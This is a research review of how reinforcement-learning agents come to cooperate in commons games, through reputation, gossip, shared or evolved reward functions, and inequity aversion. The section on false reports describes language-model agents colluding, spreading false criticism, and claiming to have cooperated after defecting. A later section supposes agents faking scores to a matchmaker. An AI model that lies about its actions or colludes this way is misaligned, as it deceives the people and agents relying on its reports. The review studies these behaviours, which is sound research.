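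The model correctly predicted how people would organise the work. When players were identifiable, both people and agents took turns at the river more often and were less likely to keep to separate stretches of it. Groups that took turns more also earned more. Being identifiable raised the turn-taking score much less in people (from 0.58 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in agents (from 0.56 to 0.75).

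These agents cooperated under random matchmaking because their designers had given them a dislike of contributing too little. They did not learn or evolve this dislike. Selection on individual return should weaken it wherever it leaves an agent with fewer apples, unless a good reputation also brings the agent apples or protects the agent from fines.

### Reputations that spread by gossip

Both experiments gave players an accurate record of contributions. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, had agents form opinions from what they could see and pass them on. Ten agents played a version of Harvest in which a beam temporarily removes its target from play. Reputations developed as follows:

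1. An agent forms a bad opinion of a player it sees taking one of the last two apples in view, and a good opinion of one that stands beside such an apple and leaves it. It also thinks badly of any player that fires at someone in good standing, and of everyone nearby when there are no apples in sight.
2. It combines each new judgement with its earlier opinion of that player, on a scale from −1 to 1.
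3. It averages its opinions with those of all agents within a certain distance, the broadcast radius.
4. A player's reputation is the average of everyone's opinions of it over recent updates. The player receives this number as extra reward at every step.

Each agent also sees players it thinks badly of in red, and players it thinks well of or has no opinion about in yellow. It can use these colours to decide whom to fire at.

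Without reputations, the average agent's harvest peaked at about 67 apples per episode and then fell to about 50 as the agents learned to strip the orchard. With reputations, it rose above 110 whether the agents gossiped or not. Gossip made the harvest more sustainable and more consistent across the ten runs. When opinions reached the whole population, the agents harvested the most and aimed the beam most accurately at players with bad reputations, but the apples were less equally shared. Wu and Silva suggest that a player with a bad reputation across the whole population gets removed repeatedly and has little chance to recover. Local gossip kept most of the gains without making the shares less equal.

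Most of the improvement in the harvest therefore came from rewarding agents for their reputation. A broadcast radius of zero stops agents from sharing opinions, but the software still averages everyone's private opinions to calculate each agent's reward. No agent could compute that average without communicating. The reputation reward is also large, since an agent with a reputation of 0.5 receives the equivalent of half an apple at every step, even when it picks nothing.

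Wu and Silva's other game, a Prisoner's Dilemma for 15 agents in randomly redrawn groups of five, shows how much this matters. Defecting always earns 1 more per round than cooperating, but having the best reputation rather than the worst is worth 2 per round. Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, and those without them always ended up defecting. The broadcast radius made little difference, probably because agents soon met most of the population. As in McKee and colleagues' model, the designers decided what counts as good behaviour and how much agents care about it.

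### When reports are false

Wu and Silva assume that agents report their opinions truthfully and leave lying to future work. According to *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, almost all models and experiments on gossip also assume it is honest, although people often have reasons to lie.

*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which agents cooperated less when they could lie. Ten agents played a donation game, in which each can give up some of its own payoff to help another, and exchanged opinions over a network. Cooperation was 0.726 when they had to pass on their opinions truthfully and 0.47 when they could manipulate them. The paper suggests keeping a trust score for each neighbour, based on how well its past gossip matched later observations.

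Comparing reports can limit the damage from false ones. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* describes evidence that people give more credit to gossip from several independent sources. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents faced two colluding attackers that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models tested, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared reports and stopped helping players that kept defecting. Weaker models sometimes defected and claimed to have cooperated, which lowered their own long-term payoffs.

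### Noise, anonymity and deception in an evolving population

None of these studies used a genetic algorithm that copies agents based on their own return. Wang and colleagues proposed adding noise, recognition across episodes and deception to their experiment but did not test them. The coin game gives a rough idea of how much error their matchmaker could tolerate.

In the earlier pool of ten agents with four cleaners, accurate ranking gave an assortment of 0.58, well above the 3/8 that cleaners need. The average assortment would fall to this threshold if the matchmaker lost its records and grouped agents at random in 30% of cases, so cleaning could survive a fair amount of random error.

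Deception would do more damage because it is not random. Suppose four of the six free-riders fake the same score as the four cleaners. The matchmaker cannot tell the two groups apart, and assortment falls to about −0.09, almost as low as when the matchmaker ignores the scores. The fakers would also earn more than the cleaners, so the genetic algorithm would spread the deception.

Anonymity should not affect a central matchmaker that keeps its own records. It would matter if agents had to choose their own groups, because a good record doesn't help an agent that others cannot recognise. Anonymity reduced cooperation among McKee and colleagues' participants but did not end it. However, they did not have to find partners, and no algorithm replaced the lower earners.

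Random noise in the reward networks' inputs should mostly slow learning, because its effects partly cancel out over many episodes, but false reports could change what agents learn. If an agent's reward network gives it reward when others eat, a co-player could claim to have eaten whenever that agent cleaned, and so train it to keep cleaning. The co-player could also claim a large reward whenever the agent left it alone with the last apples in a patch. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing exact rewards with something like a smile or a frown, which would allow false reports if agents could choose when to smile.

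## One evolved reward function for the whole group

Wang and colleagues also got cooperation with random matchmaking. They gave all five players in an episode the same reward network, which the genetic algorithm copied according to how much the group earned. The players did not need partners who already cooperated, because everyone they met was learning from the same reward function.

### Two populations and two kinds of fitness

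The system holds 50 policy networks in one population and the reward networks in another. Training repeats these steps:

1. The system draws five policy networks and one reward network at random.
2. The five agents play for 1,000 steps. At each step, the software updates a running total of every player's recent rewards.
3. The reward network converts the five totals into an intrinsic reward. It does this once for each player, with that player's own total in first place.
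4. Each policy network trains on its extrinsic reward plus its intrinsic reward.
5. After the episode, each policy's fitness moves towards its own return, and the reward network's fitness moves towards the collective return. Intrinsic reward counts towards neither.
6. After the burn-in period, the genetic algorithm copies and mutates the fitter members of each population.

Suppose the five players earn 200, 150, 100, 50 and 0. The policy that earned 0 moves closer to being overwritten, even if its cleaning made all 500 apples possible. The reward network, however, is credited with the group's total of 500, no matter who ate the apples.

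Wang and colleagues separated the populations of reward networks and policies so that reward networks would compete only with each other and would have to work with many different policies. A reward network that belonged to a single agent could instead spread just because that agent was skilful.

Random pairing makes it harder to explain how a good reward network outcompetes the others. A policy plays under each of the 50 reward networks in only about 2% of its episodes. If one network leads agents to learn cleaning, those agents also clean when they play under the other 49, which raises those networks' fitness too. The other networks benefit from cleaning they didn't produce, just as agents that don't clean benefit from those that do.

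A good network can outscore the rest only if agents behave differently when they play under it. Agents may be able to tell one reward function from another by remembering recent rewards, but Wang and colleagues do not report whether they did.

### Calculating the intrinsic reward

Player $i$ learns from the total reward

$$r_i = r_i^E + u(\mathbf{f}_i), \qquad u(\mathbf{f}) = \mathbf{v}^{\mathrm T}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm T}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\big),$$

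where $r_i^E$ is the extrinsic reward and $u$ is the intrinsic reward. The list $\mathbf{f}_i$ contains the five players' recent totals. For player $j$, the total at step $t$ is

$$e_j^t = 0.975\,e_j^{t-1} + r_j^{E,t}.$$

The total settles at 40 times the number of apples eaten per step, so a player who eats one apple every ten steps has a total of about 4.

The reward network has two hidden nodes. Each multiplies the five totals by its own weights (a column of $\mathbf{W}$), sums the products and adds a bias from $\mathbf{b}$. The ReLU function then replaces a negative result with zero. The output weights in $\mathbf{v}$ determine how much each node adds to the intrinsic reward or subtracts from it. Only 14 numbers evolve, ten in $\mathbf{W}$ and two each in $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{v}$.

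If a cleaner has eaten nothing lately and its co-players' totals are 6, 2, 4 and 8, its input is $(0, 6, 2, 4, 8)$. With illustrative first-layer weights of 0.2, no bias and $\mathbf{v} = (0.5, 0)$, the first node gives $0.2 \times 20 = 4$, and the intrinsic reward is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. The cleaner gets this reward at every step as long as the others keep eating at the same pace.

All five players would get a reward of 2 in this example, because a player's own apples have the same weight as anyone else's. If the weight on a player's own total were 0 instead, the cleaner would still get 2, but the player with a total of 8 would get only 1.2. A shared reward function can therefore give each player a different reward.

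With these weights, each apple eaten gives every player intrinsic reward worth about 2.9 after discounting, because its effect on the running total fades slowly. The player who eats it also gets 1 from the game. Eating an apple is still better than watching someone else eat it, but the values are now 3.9 and 2.9 instead of 1 and 0.

In the earlier example, cleaning left an agent 4 apples worse off and its group 20 better off. With the illustrative weights, those 20 apples would give the agent an intrinsic reward of about 58, a strong incentive to learn to clean.

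A player that did nothing would get the same 2 per step, so an agent has to learn over many episodes that cleaning, not standing still, raises the reward. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) describe this limitation of their own reward-sharing method in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. Other players' rewards add noise and slow an agent's learning when they have little to do with what the agent does.

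### Returns, equality and fining

With random matchmaking, populations that shared a reward network earned as much as those with individual reward networks and assortative matchmaking, and as much as the agents Hughes and colleagues had trained with a hand-designed dislike of inequality. Hughes and colleagues had to search for suitable coefficients, whereas the genetic algorithm found the reward network's weights during training.

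Equality was very high in Harvest but lower and less stable in Cleanup, even when the Cleanup group earned a lot. A group can do well in Cleanup with some players at the river and others in the orchard, so it doesn't need equal returns.

An experiment without evolution, in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), produced an extreme version of this. Each agent in Cleanup received its own reward plus a multiple of everyone else's. In every solution where the group scored more than 20 points, at least one agent scored no higher than 0. If two of five players earn nothing and the other three earn equal amounts, equality is 0.6.

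Selection on policies may make a split between full-time cleaners and pickers unstable in Wang and colleagues' populations. The genetic algorithm is likely to replace a cleaner's policy with a copy of a picker's, and the copy then has to learn to clean from the shared reward. This could be one reason equality in Cleanup kept fluctuating, although the paper does not test this explanation.

Players fined each other less under the best shared reward networks in Harvest. This fits selection on collective return, because every fine lowers the group's total. But players fined each other more under shared networks that used forecasts of reward instead of past rewards, even though these networks were selected in the same way.

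### Looking back and looking ahead

The running total measures what each player has recently received, so it is a retrospective feature. Wang and colleagues also tried a prospective feature, based on what each player expects to receive. Every agent already has such a forecast, called a value estimate, because its learning algorithm uses one to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected. In the prospective version, the reward network took the five agents' forecasts of extrinsic reward as its inputs.

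Forecasts should have an advantage over running totals in both games. When an agent cleans the river, its co-players can expect more apples before any have grown, so the cleaner could be rewarded at once. In Harvest, a player who has just stripped a patch has a high running total, even though everyone can now expect fewer apples.

When players shared a reward network, the prospective version beat the PBT baseline, but it generally earned less than the retrospective version and was less stable. In Harvest, it also led to less equal returns. Wang and colleagues suggest that the forecasts help only once agents have learned to make good ones. Early in Cleanup, an agent that has never seen an apple has no reason to expect more of them when the river gets cleaner.

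The prospective version performed very well when training could also adjust the networks that produced the other players' forecasts. Normally, training treats those forecasts as fixed numbers. Wang and colleagues mention the result without showing the data, and they did not pursue it because agents that can change each other's networks are no longer learning independently, which makes them a poor model of animals or people.

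The weakness may be inaccurate forecasts rather than looking ahead itself. Wei and colleagues avoided forecasts by waiting until an episode ended and using the rewards each player went on to receive. They trained pairs of agents with a hand-designed reward that combined altruism and fairness, and compared them with agents penalized for inequality in past rewards.

| Collective return per episode, two players | Cleanup | Harvest |
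|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness, future rewards | 310 | 720 |
| Inequity aversion, past rewards | 140 | 430 |
| Own reward only | 120 | 490 |

The Cleanup scores are averages of ten runs of a harder version in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. The Harvest comparison used a single random seed. The two social rewards differ both in what they value and in whether they look forwards or backwards, so the higher scores cannot be attributed to looking ahead alone.

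### The weights that evolved

The best reward networks had different output weights in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two weights evolved to near zero. In Harvest, both became large, with opposite signs. The biases followed a similar pattern.

Wang and colleagues take this to mean that Cleanup needed only a simple preference that makes it rewarding for an agent when others are rewarded. They suggest, more tentatively, that Harvest needed a more complex function to stop agents from overharvesting.

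The network's structure fits this interpretation of Cleanup. The first-layer weights were all positive, so a single node can only add players' rewards together, whereas a dislike of inequality requires subtracting one player's reward from another's. The evolved agents therefore matched those of Hughes and colleagues in Cleanup with a different preference, closer to sharing in everyone's success than to envy or guilt.

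A network with two nodes whose output weights have opposite signs could discourage overharvesting. In an invented example, both nodes have first-layer weights of 0.2, the second has a bias of −6, and the output weights are 0.5 and −1.

| Apples the group picks per step | Sum of recent totals | First node | Second node | Intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
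| 1 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 10 | −2 |

The second node stays at zero until the group picks more than 0.75 apples per step, and then lowers the reward. A group that picks 400 apples in the first 200 steps averages two per step, so the node would lower every member's reward.

Other functions also fit this description. For example, if one node gave more weight to a player's own apples and the other to its co-players' apples, the difference between their outputs would compare the player with the group, much as inequity aversion does. The signs of the output weights alone don't show which function evolved.

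Wang and colleagues describe the first-layer weights as arbitrary apart from being positive, because co-players were drawn at random and there was little pressure to treat one input differently from another. This reasoning makes sense for the weights on the four co-players, who could be anyone, but it does not explain why the weight on a player's own total should be arbitrary, since that total is always the first input.

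The published weights also come from a single point in each population's training, after 150 million steps. Wang and colleagues do not report repeat runs, so some of the difference between the games could be due to chance.

### Sharing and group fitness

Shared reward networks differed from individual ones in that all five players had the same network and selection used the group's return instead of the individual's. Wang and colleagues made both changes at once, along with adding the separate population for reward networks, so their experiment cannot show which change was necessary.

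In theory, group fitness could work without a shared reward network. Suppose each agent has its own network but is copied according to its group's return. The cleaning mutant from the earlier example raises the return of every group it joins by 20. Its average rival gains only about 1.6 because it rarely plays with the mutant, so the mutation should spread.

Sharing one reward network could also work without an explicit rule that rewards group success. If five players use the same network, their average individual return is the collective return divided by five, so scoring networks by either number produces the same ranking. The two rules would differ only if fitness depended on something like the highest individual return.

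*Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) tested all four combinations with simulated robots that did not learn during their lives. Teams of ten collected tokens. A robot could carry a small token alone and earn 1 point for itself. A large token took at least two robots to carry and earned 1 point for every team member, including those that had not helped. Robots that helped carry large tokens therefore fell behind teammates that collected small ones.

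| Within a team | Selection based on | What the robots collected | Reward networks in Cleanup and Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different controllers | individual score | mostly small tokens | failed in Cleanup, moderate gain in Harvest |
| Different controllers | team score | mostly large tokens | not tested |
| Same controller | individual score | mostly large tokens | not tested |
| Same controller | team score | mostly large tokens | high returns in both games |

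The robot and reward-network columns match in both rows where Wang and colleagues have results. When all ten robots had the same controller, selecting individuals worked as well as selecting teams, for the reason given above. These same-controller teams also earned the highest scores.

Selecting whole teams of robots with different controllers preserved cooperation, but these teams scored no higher than teams whose members were selected individually. Waibel and colleagues explain that team selection is inefficient because good controllers may be in bad teams and bad controllers in good ones. This should be less of a problem in Wang and colleagues' setup, which draws new groups for every episode and averages fitness over about a thousand episodes.

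Theory and the robot results therefore both suggest that either change could have been enough to make selection favour cooperation, and that sharing may be the more efficient one. The comparison is limited because the robots' tasks did not benefit from specialisation. In Cleanup, five identical players might all go to the river. Sharing only the reward network avoids this because the five policies can still learn different roles.

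### A selfish reward network in one seat

All five players always used the same reward network, so no group contained both selfish and cooperative networks. Nobody tested whether a selfish network could invade a cooperating group.

In the cleaning example, five players who all clean each end up 20 apples better off than if nobody did. If one of them instead has a reward network that always outputs zero, it learns to stop cleaning. That selfish player then gains 24 apples while the other four gain 14 each, so the group's total gain falls from 100 to 80.

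The selfish network would spread if selection used individual return, because its user does better than players in fully cooperative groups, but it would lose if selection used collective return, because its group does worse. Testing a group with one selfish player under each selection rule would therefore show whether group fitness can protect cooperation when players do not have to share a reward network.

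Wang and colleagues' algorithm gives all five players in a group the same reward network, so it never compares a selfish network with a cooperative one inside the same group. If the network is selfish and the players respond to it, the whole group stops cleaning and the network scores badly. In terms of the Price equation, reward networks vary only between groups, so the within-group part of selection, which favours free-riders, is zero for them by design.

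Waibel and colleagues ran something close to an invasion test on their robots. They first gave the points for a large token only to the two robots that carried it. After 300 generations of selection on individual scores, teams with different controllers collected mostly large tokens. They then split those points among all ten team members. Robots that collected small tokens now had an advantage over their teammates, and cooperation quickly collapsed. Average scores also fell, even though selection had favoured the highest scorers throughout.

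### Was group selection put in by hand?

One objection is that the experimenters built cooperation into the setup. They gave everyone in a group the same reward function and let the group's success determine which functions spread. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, calls this a "group-selection-like setting" that coupled the group members' fitnesses.

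Wang and colleagues point out that their model is not standard group selection. Policies still compete on individual return and keep changing which reward network they play under, so no group reproduces as a unit. Cooperation survived even though the genetic algorithm kept favouring policies that ate more than their co-players, which makes the result more interesting than if every part of the agent had been selected for the group's benefit.

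But individual competition between policies does not resolve the objection to how the reward networks evolved. An agent can learn to be selfish only under the reward function it is given, and it cannot keep a more selfish one for itself. Learning may also undo much of the selection on policies, because a copied picker trains on the shared reward for thousands of episodes before the algorithm can replace it.

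Wang and colleagues also argue that nature contains similar modular arrangements. One of their examples is the plasmid, a small piece of DNA that can move between bacteria. If a plasmid carries a gene for a cooperative trait, it can infect a cell that was free-riding and make it cooperate.

Unlike the reward networks, the plasmid model has been tested for invasion. Mc Ginty, Rankin and Brown (2011), in *Horizontal Gene Transfer and The Evolution of Bacterial Cooperation*, started from an earlier model of a cooperative plasmid in a population of free-riders. The plasmid can spread if its transmission rate exceeds the sum of the fitness lost by cooperating, the fitness lost by carrying the plasmid, and the rate at which dividing cells lose it.

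Mc Ginty and colleagues then added a plasmid that spreads in the same way but has no gene for cooperation. Its carriers avoid the fitness loss from cooperating but still use what their neighbours produce. In a well-mixed population, this plasmid always displaces the cooperative one, so the same social dilemma arises between plasmids.

Cooperative plasmids could survive when the bacteria lived in separate patches. Patches of cooperators spread to empty sites more often and died out less often, which could compensate for takeovers by free-riders. The model treats each patch as uniform, much as Wang and colleagues give each group a single reward network. But the model includes a rate at which free-riders take over cooperative patches, which the reward-network experiment lacks.

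Evidence from real bacteria further weakens the analogy. Dewar, Belcher and colleagues examined 4,648 genomes from 146 species in *Genes for cooperation are not more likely to be carried by plasmids* (2024). If moving between cells helped to maintain cooperation, a larger share of plasmid genes than of chromosome genes should be cooperative, but they found a smaller share. An average genome had about 6 cooperative genes on plasmids and 87 on chromosomes. The researchers conclude that kin selection is enough to explain bacterial cooperation.

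*Is cooperation favored by horizontal gene transfer?* reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. It also discusses an experiment with *Salmonella* in which a plasmid helped a cooperative trait invade, but the trait remained stable only when populations repeatedly shrank to a few cells, which made neighbouring cells closely related. Plasmids show that part of an organism can spread separately from the rest, but cooperative genes on a plasmid seem to need the same assortment as cooperative genes on a chromosome.

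Wang and colleagues also suggest that a shared reward network could represent a cultural norm, which spreads according to how well the groups that follow it do. This analogy fits better because people can adopt the norms of a more successful group without either group replacing the other. But a norm also has to survive inside each group, where someone may do better by ignoring it while everyone else follows it. Players in the experiment don't have that option, because they cannot refuse the reward network they are given.

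## How much reward sharing learners need when nothing evolves

In Wang and colleagues' best populations, evolved reward networks shaped what agents learned while also competing under selection. Experiments without a genetic algorithm isolate the effect of the reward, because researchers choose the reward, agents learn from it, and no algorithm copies or replaces the agents.

### Selfish learners and the time-out beam

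Perolat and colleagues' agents learned only from their own apples. Training went through three phases:

1. **Naivety.** For about 900 episodes, the orchard stays healthy. Agents begin by wandering at random and picking the apples they come across, then learn to head for the denser patches. They soon stop firing the beam because it brings them nothing.
2. **Tragedy.** Agents have become so good at harvesting that the apples have no time to grow back. At the worst point, the orchard is bare about 500 steps into an episode.
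3. **Maturity.** From about episode 1,500, agents start using the beam again, first when apples are scarce and later even when they are plentiful. With some players out of the game, the orchard recovers, and the harvest ends slightly above its original level.

The recovery depended heavily on the beam. When the researchers disabled it, agents often stripped the orchard before the end of the episode.

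In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it. Like an agent playing alone, it could leave apples unpicked without losing them to others. The other eleven depleted the rest of the map and earned less. On maps with walled regions and single entrances, keeping others out also led to more unequal harvests.

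Selfish agents fired the beam more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, but the group would have earned the most if seven players had not used it.

Wang and colleagues' agents could not solve Harvest by removing other players, because their beam only fines the player it hits. In Cleanup, removing players would not clean the river.

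### From selfish reward to common reward

The most detailed evidence on reward sharing comes from *SocialJax*. Guo and colleagues trained seven agents at a time in Cleanup and Harvest and varied how much of their reward they shared. They used reward exchange, a method from *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. Each of $n$ agents keeps a proportion $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among its co-players, so agent $i$ learns from

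$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

The ratio between the weight on one co-player's reward and the weight on the agent's own is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1-s}{(n-1)\,s}.$$

Agents are selfish at a ratio of 0. At a ratio of 1, every player's reward has the same weight, so all the agents learn from a common reward.

In the coin game with five players and a doubled pot, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the others' combined payoff by 1.6. With reward exchange, a player prefers to contribute if the ratio is above 3/8. Assortment had to exceed the same threshold for contributors to spread under selection, because sharing and assortment both make the benefit to others count.

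A ratio of 3/8 means that each player keeps 40% of its reward. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* calls this proportion the game's self-interest level, the largest share of reward that agents can keep while all still prefer to cooperate.

The table shows the weights for seven players and the average collective returns, with standard deviations.

| Ratio | Weight on own apple | Weight on each co-player's apple | Cleanup | Open Harvest |
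|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 1 | 0 | 0 ± 0 | 67 ± 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1,260 ± 87 | 70 ± 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1,780 ± 340 | 283 ± 42 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 1,310 ± 410 | 393 ± 21 |
| 1 (common reward) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 970 ± 90 | 420 ± 35 |

The selfish agents scored 0 in Cleanup, as did Wang and colleagues' PBT baseline, although no algorithm was copying the high scorers. Selfish learning alone can therefore produce this failure. The same kind of learner did clean at a ratio of 0.25, so the task's difficulty alone does not explain the score of 0.

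With six co-players, a ratio of 0.25 means that each learner gives away 60% of its reward. That was enough to raise returns in Cleanup but made almost no difference in open Harvest, where returns rose only at a ratio of 0.5.

The best ratio is less certain than it looks from the averages. In Cleanup, the results at 0.5 and 0.75 overlap, though 0.5 clearly beats a common reward. Guo and colleagues looked for the smallest ratio that reached 95% of the best return, and so concluded that open Harvest requires a common reward. A ratio of 0.75 reached 94%, and the difference is well within the variation between runs.

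Agents needed to share less reward when walls divided the map. In a version of Harvest with two rooms, each with one entrance, a ratio of 0.25 raised the return from 71 to 191, and 0.75 met the 95% standard. A single defector can quickly ruin the harvest for everyone on the open map, but with rooms, a defector that has stripped one must find the entrance to the other before it can do more damage.

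### Why full sharing hurts in Cleanup and helps in Harvest

If cooperation raises the group's total, a common reward always gives agents an incentive to cooperate. The lower Cleanup return at a ratio of 1 therefore probably comes from difficulty in learning, and Guo and colleagues suggest two reasons.

Giving every agent the same reward creates two problems for learners. The first is credit assignment, the problem of working out which action led to a reward. When seven agents share a reward, each one's reward rises whenever any of them eats, whether or not its own last action helped. The second is the lazy-agent problem. An agent that does nothing useful is still rewarded for its co-players' work, so it has little to learn from.

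Under the weights in the table, a cleaner that eats nothing itself gains 0.125 from each apple that others eat at a ratio of 0.5 and 0.143 at a ratio of 1, so full sharing makes cleaning only slightly more rewarding. Full sharing also removes a clear reason to pick apples. At a ratio of 0.5, an agent in the orchard gains an extra 0.125 by picking an apple instead of leaving it to someone else, but at a ratio of 1 it gains nothing extra.

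In Harvest, the same indifference is useful because, at a ratio of 1, no agent gains by being first to the last apple in a patch. At a ratio of 0.5, an apple is worth twice as much to the agent that picks it as to any other, so agents still have some reason to race for it. Harvest agents also have less trouble discovering how to earn a reward, since the map is full of apples when an episode begins.

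This explanation fits the returns, but Guo and colleagues did not test it directly. It also does not require one agent to be permanently lazy. In their main training runs, a single policy network controlled all seven agents, so they learned the same behavior. Using separate networks instead produced nearly the same learning curves under both selfish and common reward.

Wei and colleagues saw a sharper division of labor between two agents with separate networks. When both learned from the group's average reward in Cleanup, one agent did all the cleaning in each of ten runs. In the harder version of the game, these pairs earned 180 per episode. Pairs trained to value both altruism and fairness cleaned about as much in total but earned 310, and both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs.

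Hughes and colleagues dismissed naive optimisation of the group's reward as ineffective because of lazy agents. The *SocialJax* results suggest a milder conclusion, since a common reward worked far better than selfish reward in both games, although a different amount of sharing worked better still in Cleanup.

More sharing also helped in Gift Refinement, where a smaller amount should already have provided the incentive to give. An agent can give away a token, which becomes three tokens for the recipient, so giving is worthwhile at any ratio above 1/3, even if the recipient never gives anything back. Yet the return was 299 at a ratio of 0.5 and 505 with a common reward. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to a strong temptation to free-ride, but giving was already worthwhile at 0.5, which suggests that learning to give and then use the tokens was also difficult.

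### Wanting equal shares is not enough

Guo and colleagues also trained agents to aim for a particular balance between their own reward and the average reward of their co-players. The target balance is an angle called social value orientation. An angle of 0° means all the reward goes to the agent, 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means all the reward goes to its co-players. The agent loses reward in proportion to how far the actual balance is from the target.

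| Target angle | Cleanup | Open Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.02 | 80 |
| 22.5° | 0.06 | 69 |
| 45° | 51 | 68 |
| 67.5° | 1,060 | 238 |
| 90° | 1,411 | 255 |

Agents that wanted equality did little better than selfish ones in Cleanup and slightly worse in Harvest. Players who strip an orchard equally fast end up with equal rewards, so a preference for equality gives them no reason to stop. Cooperation appeared when agents wanted their co-players to earn, on average, about 2.4 times as much as they did (an angle of 67.5°).

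The most altruistic agents still earned much less in open Harvest than agents with a common reward, which earned 420. Guo and colleagues explain that agents at high angles may leave apples for others even when picking them would do no harm.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues had already obtained cooperation in both games with a dislike of inequality, known as inequity aversion. Their starting point was a formula from behavioural economics:

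$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for earning less than others, which resembles envy, and the $\beta$ term penalises it for earning more, which resembles guilt. Players in a grid game rarely eat at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals of recent rewards. Their strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

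These two penalties led agents to clean or to fine others, which a simple target of equal shares did not, but each penalty worked mainly in one game.

**Guilt in Cleanup.** An agent that has been eating apples while others clean can reduce its lead by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. Groups in which all five agents had the guilt penalty earned a high collective return without relying on fines. When fewer agents had it, the others could exploit them.

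A simplified model from the paper helps explain why guilt needs company. Suppose that in the short run cooperating pays $c$ and defecting pays $d$, with $d > c$. If $x$ of $N$ players cooperate, a defector is ahead of the group average by $(d-c)x/N$. With a guilt weight of $g$, defecting is worth

$$d - g\,(d-c)\,\frac{x}{N},$$

which is less than $c$ only when $x/N$ is greater than $1/g$. With $g = 2$, for example, over half the group must already cooperate. Guilt has no effect at all when everyone defects, because then nobody is ahead.

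In Harvest, one envious agent in a group of five was enough to make harvesting sustainable, because it fined greedy players. Suppose one player's recent total is 8 and everyone else's is 0. With $\alpha = 5$, the envious agent receives a penalty of 10 at every step. If it fines the leader, it loses 1 unit of reward and the leader drops far behind. The agent is then slightly behind the other three players, but its penalty falls to about 4. A selfish learner would have no such immediate reason to fine.

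Envy achieved this, but the group lost a large part of its harvest to fines. Envy did not help in Cleanup, where a fine can punish a player for staying in the orchard but does not make cleaning rewarding. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest, where the difference between players' recent totals changes quickly with the position of the apples and is a poor guide to who is harvesting sustainably.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward, the benefits of guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest disappeared. Both penalties normally arrive while an agent is taking too much, long before the damage reduces the group's rewards. Without that immediate penalty, agents have to connect their behaviour with much later losses.

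Inequity aversion also needs careful tuning. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that it did not produce cooperation in their Prisoner's Dilemma with either the original or the rescaled payoffs. Another method, in which agents learn how much to reward each other, worked with the original payoffs but did worse after rescaling, even though the dilemma was the same.

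The proposed alternative, DRIVE, sets the size of a transfer by the difference between players' rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour compares that reward with its own recent average, and the difference adjusts both agents' learning signals.

Suppose a defector gets 4, a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator's recent average is also 0. DRIVE moves 4 from the defector's signal to the cooperator's, so they swap payoffs. Against a cooperator, cooperating now gives 3 and defecting gives 0. Against a defector, cooperating gives 4 and defecting gives 1. Cooperating is better in both cases, and multiplying all the payoffs by the same number does not change that. But agents must report their rewards truthfully and accept the deduction.

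### Caring more about similar agents

Reward exchange gives every co-player the same weight. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, instead weighted other agents' payoffs by genetic similarity. Each agent had a genotype, a short list of genes, and learned from the inclusive reward

$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j\neq i} h_{ij}\,r_j,$$

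where $h_{ij}$ is the fraction of genes that agents $i$ and $j$ have in common. Dividing the reward-exchange formula by $s$ gives the same expression, with the ratio in place of $h$. A ratio of 0.5 therefore makes an agent treat every co-player as if they shared half their genes.

The first experiment had 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each. Every agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma with all the others. Agents could recognise their opponents and learn a separate action for each, but they did not know their opponents' genes. They learned to cooperate with an opponent when $h$ was greater than $c/b$, where $c$ is the cost of helping and $b$ is the benefit to the other player, which matches Hamilton's rule. For example, if helping costs 1 and gives 2.5, an agent should cooperate with opponents that share at least three of its six genes. Without the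 inclusive reward, all the agents defected.

The match follows from the reward. Helping changes an agent's inclusive reward by $-c + hb$, so any learner that finds the better action will follow the rule. The experiment confirms that agents can learn to do so from experience, but it does not show that evolution would produce such a reward.

The similarity measure also differs from relatedness in biology, which compares two individuals' similarity with the population average. In this population, two genotypes chosen at random share half their genes on average, so their relatedness is about zero. But the inclusive reward makes each agent weight the other's reward as heavily as Hamilton's rule would for full siblings.

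In the second experiment, agents could not tell their opponents apart and had to use one action for everyone. Eight communities each contained eight genetically identical agents. When most of an agent's connections were within its own community, the inclusive reward produced more cooperation. Some agents cooperated even without it.

Both experiments used matrix games on networks. Rosseau and colleagues left games with space and time for future work, so these results don't show whether similarity-weighted rewards would help agents learn to clean a river.

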